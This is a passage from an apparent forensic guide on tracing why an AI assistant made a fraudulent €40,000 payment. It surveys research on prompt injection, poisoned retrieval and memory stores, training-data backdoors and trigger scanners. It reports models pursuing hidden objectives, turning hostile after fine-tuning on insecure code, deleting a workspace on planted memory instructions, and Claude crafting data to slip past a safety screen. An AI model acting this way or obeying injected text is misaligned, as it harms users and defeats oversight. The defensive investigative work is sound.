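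Without the weights, the investigator has to rely on the model's behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends varied prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent on 42% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 31%, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. No single threshold would work for every case, because heavy fine-tuning can remove much of the resemblance. *Stemma* (2026) reports more consistent results than earlier methods across different kinds of adaptation, but warns that fingerprints based on particular responses can shift when the prompt changes or the model is adapted.

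Lineage is also weaker evidence than identity, because an intruder's backdoored version of the approved model would be a genuine descendant of it.

### What an outside investigator still cannot establish

If the model's weights are secret, an outsider can't use TOPLOC or DiFR without the provider's help. The remaining option is usually to compare the service's answers with its own earlier ones, which Gao and colleagues' test can do. A company that saved several hundred answers to fixed prompts before the incident could use the test to check whether the model has changed since. A company without such a baseline should collect one on the first day of the investigation. That baseline can't show which model ran during the incident, but it may reveal a later update before the investigator mistakes the new model for the old one.

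Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context behind it. A version name in a log doesn't provide this. Attested hardware could supply much of the link if the software signed all of these details with every answer. Without that link, an outsider who tests the model after the incident has to assume it is the same model that caused the harm.

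Proving that the model was substituted does not establish who substituted it. The company's own records may help more with that than any test of the model. If its network logs show that the payment request went to an unfamiliar address, the investigator should look for an intruder who changed the settings. If the request went to the usual provider, the change probably happened on the provider's side, and only the provider's records are likely to show whether it was an update, a cheaper substitute or a break-in.

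## Searching the model's inputs for planted instructions

If the approved model did write the order for the €40,000 payment, the investigator next checks its inputs for prompt injection. The investigator rebuilds the full context window, marks where each passage came from, looks for hidden text and instructions, and ranks the passages by their influence on the payment. The last step is to find out who could have written the most influential passage.

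### Rebuilding the context and marking its sources

If the scaffolding saved every context window, the investigator only has to export all the windows from the task. The window from the payment step may not contain the forged invoice, because the assistant may have read it ten steps earlier and then replaced it with a summary.

Otherwise the investigator has to reassemble the window from the system prompt, messages, tool results and documents, using the scaffolding's own code. The result can be checked against the provider's token count, which is usually recorded for each request because providers charge by the token. If the provider counted 9,655 tokens and the rebuilt window has 9,400, the rebuilt window is missing 255 tokens, which is enough to hold an instruction.

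The investigator then labels each passage with its source, the time it entered the context window and who could have written it. "Pay without asking for approval" may be a normal rule in the system prompt, which only the operator can edit, but it does not belong in a supplier's invoice. Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to record the full origin of outside data. Labels added after an incident are less reliable. For example, if the same paragraph appears in an email and a policy document, the investigator may not be able to tell which copy the model received.

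### Looking for hidden text and instructions

An investigator can start by looking for text that people can't see. Software that extracts a document's text for a model often discards colour and size, so white or tiny type reaches the model looking like any other text. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a newspaper investigation which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI. The investigator can compare the document as it appears on screen with the text the model received. Any extra text needs an explanation, though it may be innocent, such as a picture description for blind readers.

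Instructions in plain sight are harder to judge, because ordinary invoices contain them too ("Please pay within 30 days"). *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding the injected part of a text in three steps:

1. **Split the text where its meaning changes abruptly.** The program represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and starts a new segment where neighbouring words have very different embeddings.
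2. **Find the injected instructions.** A detector tells a small model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, an instruction in the text has probably diverted it. The program uses a binary search to find the earliest segment at which the text so far sets off the detector, removes that segment, and continues until the rest passes.
3. **Find the injected data that goes with them**, such as an account number. For the segments after an instruction, the program computes

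inconsistency = log P(later text | earlier clean text) − log P(later text | earlier clean text + suspect segments)

If the result is positive, the suspect segments make the rest of the document less predictable, so they probably don't belong there.

Jia and colleagues measured how closely the text their search located matched the injected text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for seven kinds of attack were between 0.94 and 0.98. In tests with an agent, where the injected text arrived in tool results, the averages ranged from 0.81 for tasks in the messaging app Slack to 0.96 for banking. The search took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor. They also designed eight attacks to defeat particular steps of the search, such as by putting the data before the instruction or mixing genuine text into it, and the scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.96.

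The method is meant for text already known to contain an injection. It also seems to work much better on short texts. When Wang and colleagues tried it on documents averaging about 11,000 words, 93% of the tokens it marked were not part of the injection, probably because its detector had not been trained on long texts. It would therefore be more useful for examining one suspicious invoice than the assistant's whole context window.

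### Measuring each passage's influence

An obvious instruction may have had no effect, while a false policy that contains no commands may have caused the payment. The investigator therefore needs to estimate how much each passage influenced the order. One way is to remove a passage and calculate how much less likely the order becomes:

drop = P(order | all passages) − P(order | all passages except this one)

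The probability of the order is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the order. The investigator can calculate it by feeding the recorded order through the model, without generating a new one.

This test fails if two invoices contain the same instruction, because removing either one leaves the other. Testing each passage by itself avoids that problem but misses passages that work only in combination. Suppose one planted document describes a fraudulent supplier as pre-approved, and another says that pre-approved suppliers need no further checks. The probabilities might be:

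| Planted documents in the context | Probability of the payment order |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Supplier description only | 3% |
| Payment rule only | 4% |
| Both | 90% |

Neither document looks important by itself. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this by averaging the increase each document produces when the documents are added in different orders. If the description comes first, it adds 1 percentage point and the rule then adds 87. If the rule comes first, it adds 2 points and the description then adds 86. The averages are 43.5 points for the description and 44.5 for the rule, so both stand out.

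Calculating Shapley values for hundreds of passages takes a long time. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) saves time by testing passages in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it would start with eight groups of 25, keep the five groups with the highest scores, split each in half and test the halves. After six rounds, five single passages would remain. When it calculates Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of the increases each passage produces, because a passage that needs a partner adds little when the partner is absent. It also runs the search with the two simpler tests and gives each passage its highest score from any of the three.

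AttnTrace uses the model's attention instead. As a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to the calculation. AttnTrace feeds the context and the recorded output through the model and averages the weights between each input token and the output. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so the method scores each passage by its five highest-weighted tokens. When several passages have the same message, they share the attention and each looks less important. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores.

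The two methods share several developers, who tested both on the same long documents. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and they divided the text into 100-word passages. Every method had to pick five passages. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages containing planted text that the method picked.

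| Method | Precision | Recall | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25% | 16–22% | 2–3 seconds |
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 13–18% | 3–8 minutes |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 6–11 minutes |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 seconds |

An instruction that crossed a boundary counted as two planted passages, so there were often more than five to find. This explains much of the gap between precision and recall.

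An investigator shouldn't expect such high precision in a real case. With only one planted instruction, TracLLM's recall was 93% but its precision was 24%, because it still returned five passages. It would also return five passages from a context with no planted text, so a ranking can't establish that there was an injection.

The forged invoice would probably rank highly even without a hidden instruction, because the model had to copy the account number from it. The investigator can learn more by dividing the invoice into sentences and measuring each one's influence on the model's choice to make a transfer, rather than on the amount or account number.

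It also helps to run a detector on only the passages that most influenced the model's output. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate adapts, flagged every clean long document. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked as most influential, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack.

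Both methods normally need access to the model's internal values, which providers of closed models don't give customers. TracLLM can compare the wording of the outputs instead of their probabilities. AttnTrace can use a small open-weight model as a stand-in, and this found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's answers. In a more realistic trial, AttnTrace used the stand-in to analyse an 18,350-word paper containing a hidden instruction, together with GPT-4o mini's favourable review of that paper. It ranked the passage with the instruction first, in 36 seconds. But this approach measures what would have influenced the stand-in, which may differ from what influenced the original model. The instructions in the GPT-5 test also contained the wrong answer, which probably made them easier to match to the output than a vague false policy would be.

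### Attackers who know the method

An attacker could write text that changes the output without attracting much of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues used an optimisation program to produce such text, and AttnTrace still found it in every successful attack. Each test had only one planted text, always at the end of the context, so this result may not apply to more complicated attacks.

Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces worked better for the attacker. AttnTrace found 77–87% of the pieces when it returned five passages. When it returned ten, it found 88–98%, but more than half of those passages contained no part of the instruction.

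Wang and colleagues prove that the Shapley version of TracLLM will find every planted passage if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is enough, provided it returns at least as many passages as the attacker planted. An attack could easily fall between those two cases, for example if any three of five passages were enough.

Asking a model for its sources is much easier to defeat. GPT-4o's precision on the planted instructions fell from 63–83% to 44–57% when the planted text included an instruction not to cite it.

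### From the passage to its author

Once a passage stands out, the investigator can use its source label to find its author. An email has a sender and a record of the servers that handled it, a document store should record who uploaded each file, and a website may log which account posted a comment. Jia and colleagues tested this kind of tracing on product reviews. For each of 30 products, they split an instruction across three reviews and mixed those reviews with seven genuine ones. PromptLocate missed 2–4% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones. A reviewer's account is only a lead, because somebody may have stolen it.

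With an agent, the investigator may first have to find the tool call that brought in the passage. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the harmful call and works back to the user's most recent request. It uses the reasoning traces to work out which results led to which later calls, and checks whether each call's action, target and limits fit the request. When calls don't fit, it traces them back to the outside text that started them.

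In Yao and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, look through the user's email and clear its working memory, between steps of the real task. If an auditor notices only the cleared memory, AgentTracer can connect it to the access key, which the company can then revoke. In 94% of cases, AgentTracer identified the call that introduced the instruction, on logs that also contained 9,000 ordinary tool calls.

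That figure depends on favourable conditions. AgentTracer needs full reasoning traces, which operators often don't have. As described earlier, these traces may also leave out an influence that arrived through a tool. Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the logs.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method that uses small open-weight models to estimate which earlier parts of the record made the agent choose its action over an alternative. The method doesn't require access to the acting model or a new run of it. It identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best method that used a leading commercial model. An investigator who relied on its top result would still have been wrong more than a third of the time. These results come from a different test, so they don't show that AgentTracer is better.

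### Poisoned retrieval stores

If a false policy in the retrieval store led to the €40,000 payment, the investigator has far more text to search. A log of which documents the software fetched for the payment reduces the search to perhaps 50 passages. Without this log, the investigator has to repeat the query on a snapshot of the store and hope that the index hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on stores of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per store, an attacker added five texts that supported a wrong answer, and the software fetched 50 texts. TracLLM found 79–89% of the planted texts in about two minutes. On the same test, AttnTrace found 89–96% in under ten seconds. PromptLocate isn't designed for attacks like this, because a false statement doesn't have to contain an instruction.

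*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, a method for finding which poisoned texts in a store caused a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that RAGForensics could match AttnTrace when each planted text was enough to mislead the model. It did poorly when the answer depended on several texts together, because it scores each one separately. For a pair of documents like the supplier description and the payment rule, TracLLM or AttnTrace would be better.

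After finding one planted document, the investigator should check everything else the same account uploaded. The methods examine only the passages behind a particular output, so they would miss a second false policy the assistant had not yet used.

### Instructions that entered through memory

An attack stored in an agent's memory can take effect weeks later. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker presents a command to delete files as a maintenance rule. The agent saves it as a user preference, retrieves it in a later session and deletes its workspace. An investigator has to trace the deletion to the memory entry, and then trace that entry to the outside text that led the agent to save it. AgentTracer would stop before reaching that text, because it traces back only as far as the latest user request.

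Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, look for poisoned memories by rerunning the agent without each memory it had retrieved:

influence = harm in the incident − harm when the agent runs without the memory

They combine this with a second score, which is higher for a memory that contradicts others on the same subject. In one test, an attacker who could only talk to a shopping agent planted memories that steered people looking for a toothbrush to a particular brand.

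When 15–20% of the memories were poisoned, attacks succeeded 50–83% of the time. After Tan and colleagues deleted the memories with the highest scores, the success rate fell to zero in five of six set-ups and to 10% in the other. Deleting the same number at random made little difference. But when about a quarter of the memories were poisoned, the success rate was still 40–87% after the deletions. At that level the poisoned memories supported one another, so removing one had little effect and none looked out of place. The researchers suggest restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory in such cases.

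These results show that the deletions usually stopped the attack, which is what an operator repairing the agent needs to know. They are weaker evidence that any particular memory was planted, since the deletions may have included legitimate memories.

The method also works less well if nobody logged which memories the agent retrieved. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum period for keeping logs may end before anyone notices an attack that builds gradually. They recommend keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can change.

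### What EchoLeak would leave behind

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the context window matters so much. Ezell and colleagues describe it as an exploit by red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, so the example is a demonstration and not an investigated theft. But the route of the attack is clear enough to work out what an investigator would expect in each record:

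| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The email with the instructions, unless somebody deleted it | Whether Copilot read it |
| File access log | Copilot opening files with the user's permissions | Whether the user had asked for that |
| Retrieval log | The email and the confidential files, fetched for the same answer | What the model did with them |
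| Context window and output | The instructions, the confidential data and the resulting answer | Who wrote the email |
| Network log | A request that carried the data out | Why the assistant produced it |

A company with only the mailbox and access logs could easily miss the attack, because the email would be one of thousands and Copilot reads company files all day. The retrieval log would be the first record to connect the email to Copilot's file access, and the saved context and output would show whether the model had received the instructions and followed them. Microsoft runs the service, so a customer might depend on it for these records.

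Public reports can't fill this gap. Ezell and colleagues note that AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning traces, which could help explain how an injection succeeded.

### Errors in both directions

An investigator may find planted text that the model ignored. In the agent tests that Jia and colleagues used, planted instructions succeeded about 92% of the time in Slack tasks but 23% in office tasks. The harm may also have happened without the planted text. In one of Wang and colleagues' retrieval tests, the model gave the attacker's wrong answer 68% of the time with planted texts in the document store and 17% of the time without them. If the same questions went wrong in both cases, the planted texts were unnecessary for about a quarter of the apparent successes. An investigator who finds a planted instruction therefore has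 reason to rerun the incident without it, as a later section describes.

Innocent text can also have the effect of an instruction. Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the model drew on a joke posted on Reddit. A traceback method can correctly identify the joke as the cause, but the investigator still has to decide whether anyone meant to mislead the model. The text's original audience can help, and so can its date, because a comment written before the product existed is very unlikely to be an attack on it.

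A text search will miss an instruction that reached the model as part of an image. If the assistant read the invoice as a picture, the investigator needs the exact image file and should run text recognition on it at several contrast settings to bring out faint writing. Text recognition can still miss an attack, because the attacker may have altered the image in a way that affects the model without forming readable words. Wang and colleagues leave extending AttnTrace to models that process images for future work. Encoded text is easier to deal with, because the investigator can search for long strings of apparently random characters and decode them. Invisible characters and instructions in a language that nobody at the company reads are also easier to deal with.

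The most serious problem is that nobody may have stored the model's full context. If a search of the mailbox and the retrieval store finds nothing, the instruction may have been on a web page that has since changed, or in a tool result that the software discarded. An unsuccessful search is therefore stronger evidence against an attack when more of the context has survived.

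## Searching the training data and the weights for a planted cause

Even if the full context window has survived and contains no planted instruction, the assistant may have paid the €40,000 because of something it learned in training. The company runs an open-weight model on its own server and may have fine-tuned it on several thousand past invoices, each paired with the right decision. If an attacker added examples to that collection, the model could have learned to approve one supplier's bills without checking them.

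An investigator can look for a planted cause in the training data or in the finished model. Training data is more useful for finding a culprit, because each example has a source and may have an author and a date. But the company has only its own invoices, while the developer keeps the far larger collection used to train the original model.

### Working back from the output to the training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, proposed the first method for tracing one wrong output back to the poisoned examples behind it. They reasoned that if a model forgets some innocent examples, it should stay at least as confident in the attacker's answer, whereas forgetting the poison should destroy that confidence. Their program therefore discards innocent data until only the poison remains:

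1. **Describe each example by its effect on the model.** The program calculates how the weights in the last layer would shift if the model were trained to have no opinion about the example. Examples that taught similar things produce similar shifts.
2. **Split the examples into two clusters** according to these shifts.
3. **Make the model forget one cluster.** Retraining from scratch would be slow, so the program briefly trains the model to be completely unsure about that cluster while still getting the rest right.
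4. **Test the wrong output again.** If the model is at least as confident in it as before, the program discards the cluster as innocent.
5. **Repeat with the remaining examples** until it can discard no more.

The program measures confidence by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. In one attack on an image-recognition model, the average results were:

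| Model tested | Loss | Probability at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 91% |
| After forgetting an innocent cluster | 0.02 | 98% |
| After forgetting a poisoned cluster | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 wrong outputs for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. On average, 98.4% to 99.8% of the examples they identified were poisoned, and they found 96.8% to 99.9% of the poisoned examples. The slowest traceback took about three and a half hours. Attackers who knew the method could make their poison resemble innocent data, but this usually made the attack fail before it did much to weaken the traceback.

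The method can also suggest that there was no poisoning. An ordinary error tends to depend on fine details of what the model learned, so making the model forget either cluster of training data should change the error. If the method can't discard either cluster in the first round, it stops and reports a cause other than poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets, and on attacks that altered only the input, and the method never identified poisoned training data as the cause.

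These results come from image and malware classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. In the main backdoor tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the investigator had the full training set. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al., 2025) ext
ends the idea to models that many participants train together without sharing their data. Its method, tested on five standard datasets, traces a wrong output to the participants who caused it.

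### Influence functions and very small amounts of poison

Influence functions are an older way to connect an output with training data. They estimate how much more likely the output would have become if one example had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that makes a text more likely fastest. H describes the curvature of the training loss as the weights change. An example gets a high score if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely.

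Shan and colleagues got less than 69% precision and recall when they used influence functions on a simple backdoor in a small image model. On a larger dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They think the accuracy was poor because poisoned examples work as a group and each contributes little by itself.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes approximations that made the calculation practical for language models with up to 52 billion weights. The calculation gives an investigator a ranked list of documents to read, but a high rank can't establish poisoning, just as it can't for passages in a context window.

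The planted documents may also be a tiny part of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If they were of average length, a random sample of 100,000 documents would have only a 15% chance of containing one. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more poisoned documents. Still, an investigator can't dismiss a few hundred suspicious documents as too few to matter.

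Clean data can cause a different problem for traceback. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor. Shan and colleagues' method assumes that an attack doesn't get weaker when the model forgets innocent data. If the clean examples helped create the backdoor, forgetting them might weaken it, and the program could then keep them in the suspicious set. The investigator might accuse whoever supplied them.

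### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

An investigator who doesn't have the training data can look for a trigger in the model itself. A saved context window from the incident makes this easier, because it should contain the trigger if there is one. A blind search is mainly useful when the input is lost, or when the investigator wants to know whether the model has other triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor any idea of what it does. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poison:

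1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. These often repeat training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the continuations.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model gives the piece little attention while processing the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
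4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain year. It often didn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger could set off the same behaviour. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

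Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, using fixed phrases as triggers. They warn that it may miss triggers that vary with the context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases close to the trigger. The scanner also depends on the model memorising the poisoned data, which doesn't always happen. Another group looked for memorised poison in a model it had backdoored and found only weak signs.

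In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the investigator knows what behaviour to look for, which is realistic after an incident. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For their simplest search, they added about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

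The researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, so the 14 successes are less impressive than they look. An investigator who tried 24,000 tokens at random might miss the trigger, and could not realistically try every phrase of several words. The company with the €40,000 payment is in a better position because it can run the same test on every supplier name on its list.

A token that produces the bad behaviour may not be a planted trigger. In one ToxScreen model, a classifier meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". In another, the planted trigger was only the 345th most effective token. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a successful token shows that someone can elicit the behaviour but doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger. They could remove most false candidates by measuring how each token changed the link between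 the model's weights and the behaviour. Planted triggers usually weakened that link much more than other tokens did.

A model can also respond to triggers the attacker didn't intend. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave after phrases related to Joe Biden, and it also misbehaved after the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. If the assistant had skipped its checks for several suppliers with similar names, the investigator couldn't assume the attacker had meant to favour all of them.

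### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights acts on each token in the early layers, then compares the result with at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original. The comparison is needed because unrelated clean fine-tunes tend to affect the same tokens. In Khilar's example, the trigger began with "Quartz ledger", and "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

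The method identified a token from the trigger of each of the 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two models with roughly 350 million weights each. It would suit the invoice company, which has the original model and could make clean fine-tunes. But nobody knows whether it works on a model 20 or 200 times that size. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it during training without reducing the model's accuracy or the backdoor's effect.

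Even with the correct trigger, an investigator doesn't know where in the model the backdoor is. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The changes to those weights were a trace of the backdoor but didn't carry it out, so resetting them would not repair the model.

Triggers based on a situation are harder to reconstruct than triggers made of particular words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer situational triggers, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internal features and a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

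### Probing the model's internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when specially built "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than a normal one. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that gave no hint of the trigger.

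Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor checking a new model won't have any. But an investigator who saved the context window from the incident has such a prompt. A high probe score on that input, with normal scores on similar invoices, would suggest that the model processed the disputed invoice unusually.

A normal score is harder to interpret, because the trigger's signal can take a route through the model that the probe doesn't cover. Several teams have studied triggers that switch a model from English to another language, as a harmless stand-in for a real backdoor. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase made a model continue in French, yet language probes still classified its middle and later layers as English. A dishonesty probe could fail in the same way just before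 a model approved a false invoice.

A backdoor can also be difficult to separate from the model's normal machinery. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that responded most to a trigger, and the ten that did most to determine the output language. About three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The backdoor largely used parts the model already relied on, so an investigator who found that familiar components had produced a payment couldn't treat this as a sign of an innocent error.

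A component that recognises the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the behaviour, while switching off other features suppressed it. Before claiming that a feature caused the harm, an investigator should therefore change that feature and check whether the output changes.

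Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search more broadly. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its behaviour in rare situations. They then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and look for groups where the activations still differ.

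One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first of 518 groups, so an auditor could have guessed the subject without knowing the trigger. This works much less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related subjects. The tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a few of the prompt groups were chosen because they were close to a trigger.

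The method's breadth is also a weakness when distinguishing attacks from faults. It flagged not only backdoors but also reward hacking, which a model can learn without any attacker. It gave a weaker signal for politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Haselhorst and colleagues say their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the model's behaviour on those topics on purpose.

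### Audits by teams who do not know what was planted

Most of these tests measure one technique on a problem that its developers chose. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whole investigations in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden goal of doing whatever a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The model learned of 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate.

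Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the goal. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, examined internal features with sparse autoencoders, and tried prompts that might expose the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the goal.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The training data also included documents that openly discussed the biases, so searching the text was probably easier than it would be after a real attack. But the teams had to decide what to look for, so the exercise is better evidence about real investigations than a scanner's score on a known type of backdoor.

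### Backdoors that no practical search can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One of their two main results applies to investigators who can only query a model. An attacker can build a backdoor that activates only for inputs carrying a valid digital signature, and finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging the signature.

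The second result applies even to an investigator with all the weights, but only for certain simple networks. The attacker chooses the network's random starting values in a special way, and no efficient test can tell them from values chosen honestly. According to Khilar, later proofs cover some image-recognition models, and one covers a class of networks for which even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the investigator.

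These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only add training examples has to rely on ordinary training to create the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this severely restricts the attacker, because training can only install a trigger that the model can learn, and an investigator with the weights should be able to reconstruct such a trigger. Khilar's own results fit the argument but cover only small models.

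How strongly a search that finds nothing counts against a backdoor therefore depends on who the suspect is. If a supplier may have poisoned a few invoices in the fine-tuning set, a thorough search that finds nothing is reasonable evidence that there is no backdoor. If the suspect trained the model or could have replaced its weights, the same result is much weaker evidence. The provenance checks described earlier are then more useful, because they can show whether the suspect had the opportunity to plant one.

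### Whether the harmful data was planted or careless

Suppose the search finds 300 fine-tuning examples that approve incomplete invoices from one supplier, and the model stops approving such invoices after unlearning those examples. The examples caused the payment, but an attacker may not have written them. A clerk may have trusted the supplier and approved its invoices for years, and the company may have exported her decisions as training data along with everyone else's. The model would then have learned the supplier's name as a trigger without anyone planning it. Shan and colleagues' method would identify the 300 examples in either case.

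The harm may not resemble the training data that caused it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and didn't disclose them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

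Researchers had chosen that data deliberately, but a company could easily collect insecure code by accident. The same kind of code didn't have this effect when users in the training examples requested it for a security class. An investigator therefore needs the complete training examples, including the requests, and shouldn't assume that broad misbehaviour requires broad poisoning or a hostile author.

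Harmless-looking data doesn't rule out an attack. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which Claude was told to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. A record that the company screened its data is therefore only modest evidence that the data was safe.

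To establish intent, the investigator has to find out how the examples got into the collection. For the 300 invoices, the most useful evidence would be:

| Evidence | What would suggest an attacker | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor accounts | The examples came from a few new accounts, or from one whose owner denies uploading them | One employee normally uploads all the invoices |
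| Upload times | They arrived together at an unusual hour, shortly before training | An automatic export runs at that time |
| Repeated phrases | They share an odd phrase, and near-identical invoices without it get the normal decision | The supplier's billing software prints the phrase on every invoice |
| The company's accounts | The invoices match no real transaction | A contractor generated artificial examples to enlarge the collection |

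The repeated phrase would probably be the strongest of these signs if the company also had near-identical invoices without it. Real business records rarely come in pairs that differ only in one meaningless phrase and the decision that follows. A burst of uploads is much weaker evidence, because most companies move data in bulk. If the company had signed a manifest of the collection, the investigator could also check whether the examples arrived after somebody approved the collection.

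As with the planted reviews, an account is only a lead. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone arranges a wrong output so that the traceback points to an innocent data provider. They advise against blaming anyone without reliable records of the data's source and human review of the result.

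## Rerunning the incident with and without the suspected cause

A hidden line in an invoice, or 300 unusual training examples, may look like the cause of the €40,000 payment but have had no effect on it. To find out, the investigator has to rerun the assistant with and without the suspected cause, using a simulated bank so that no real money moves.

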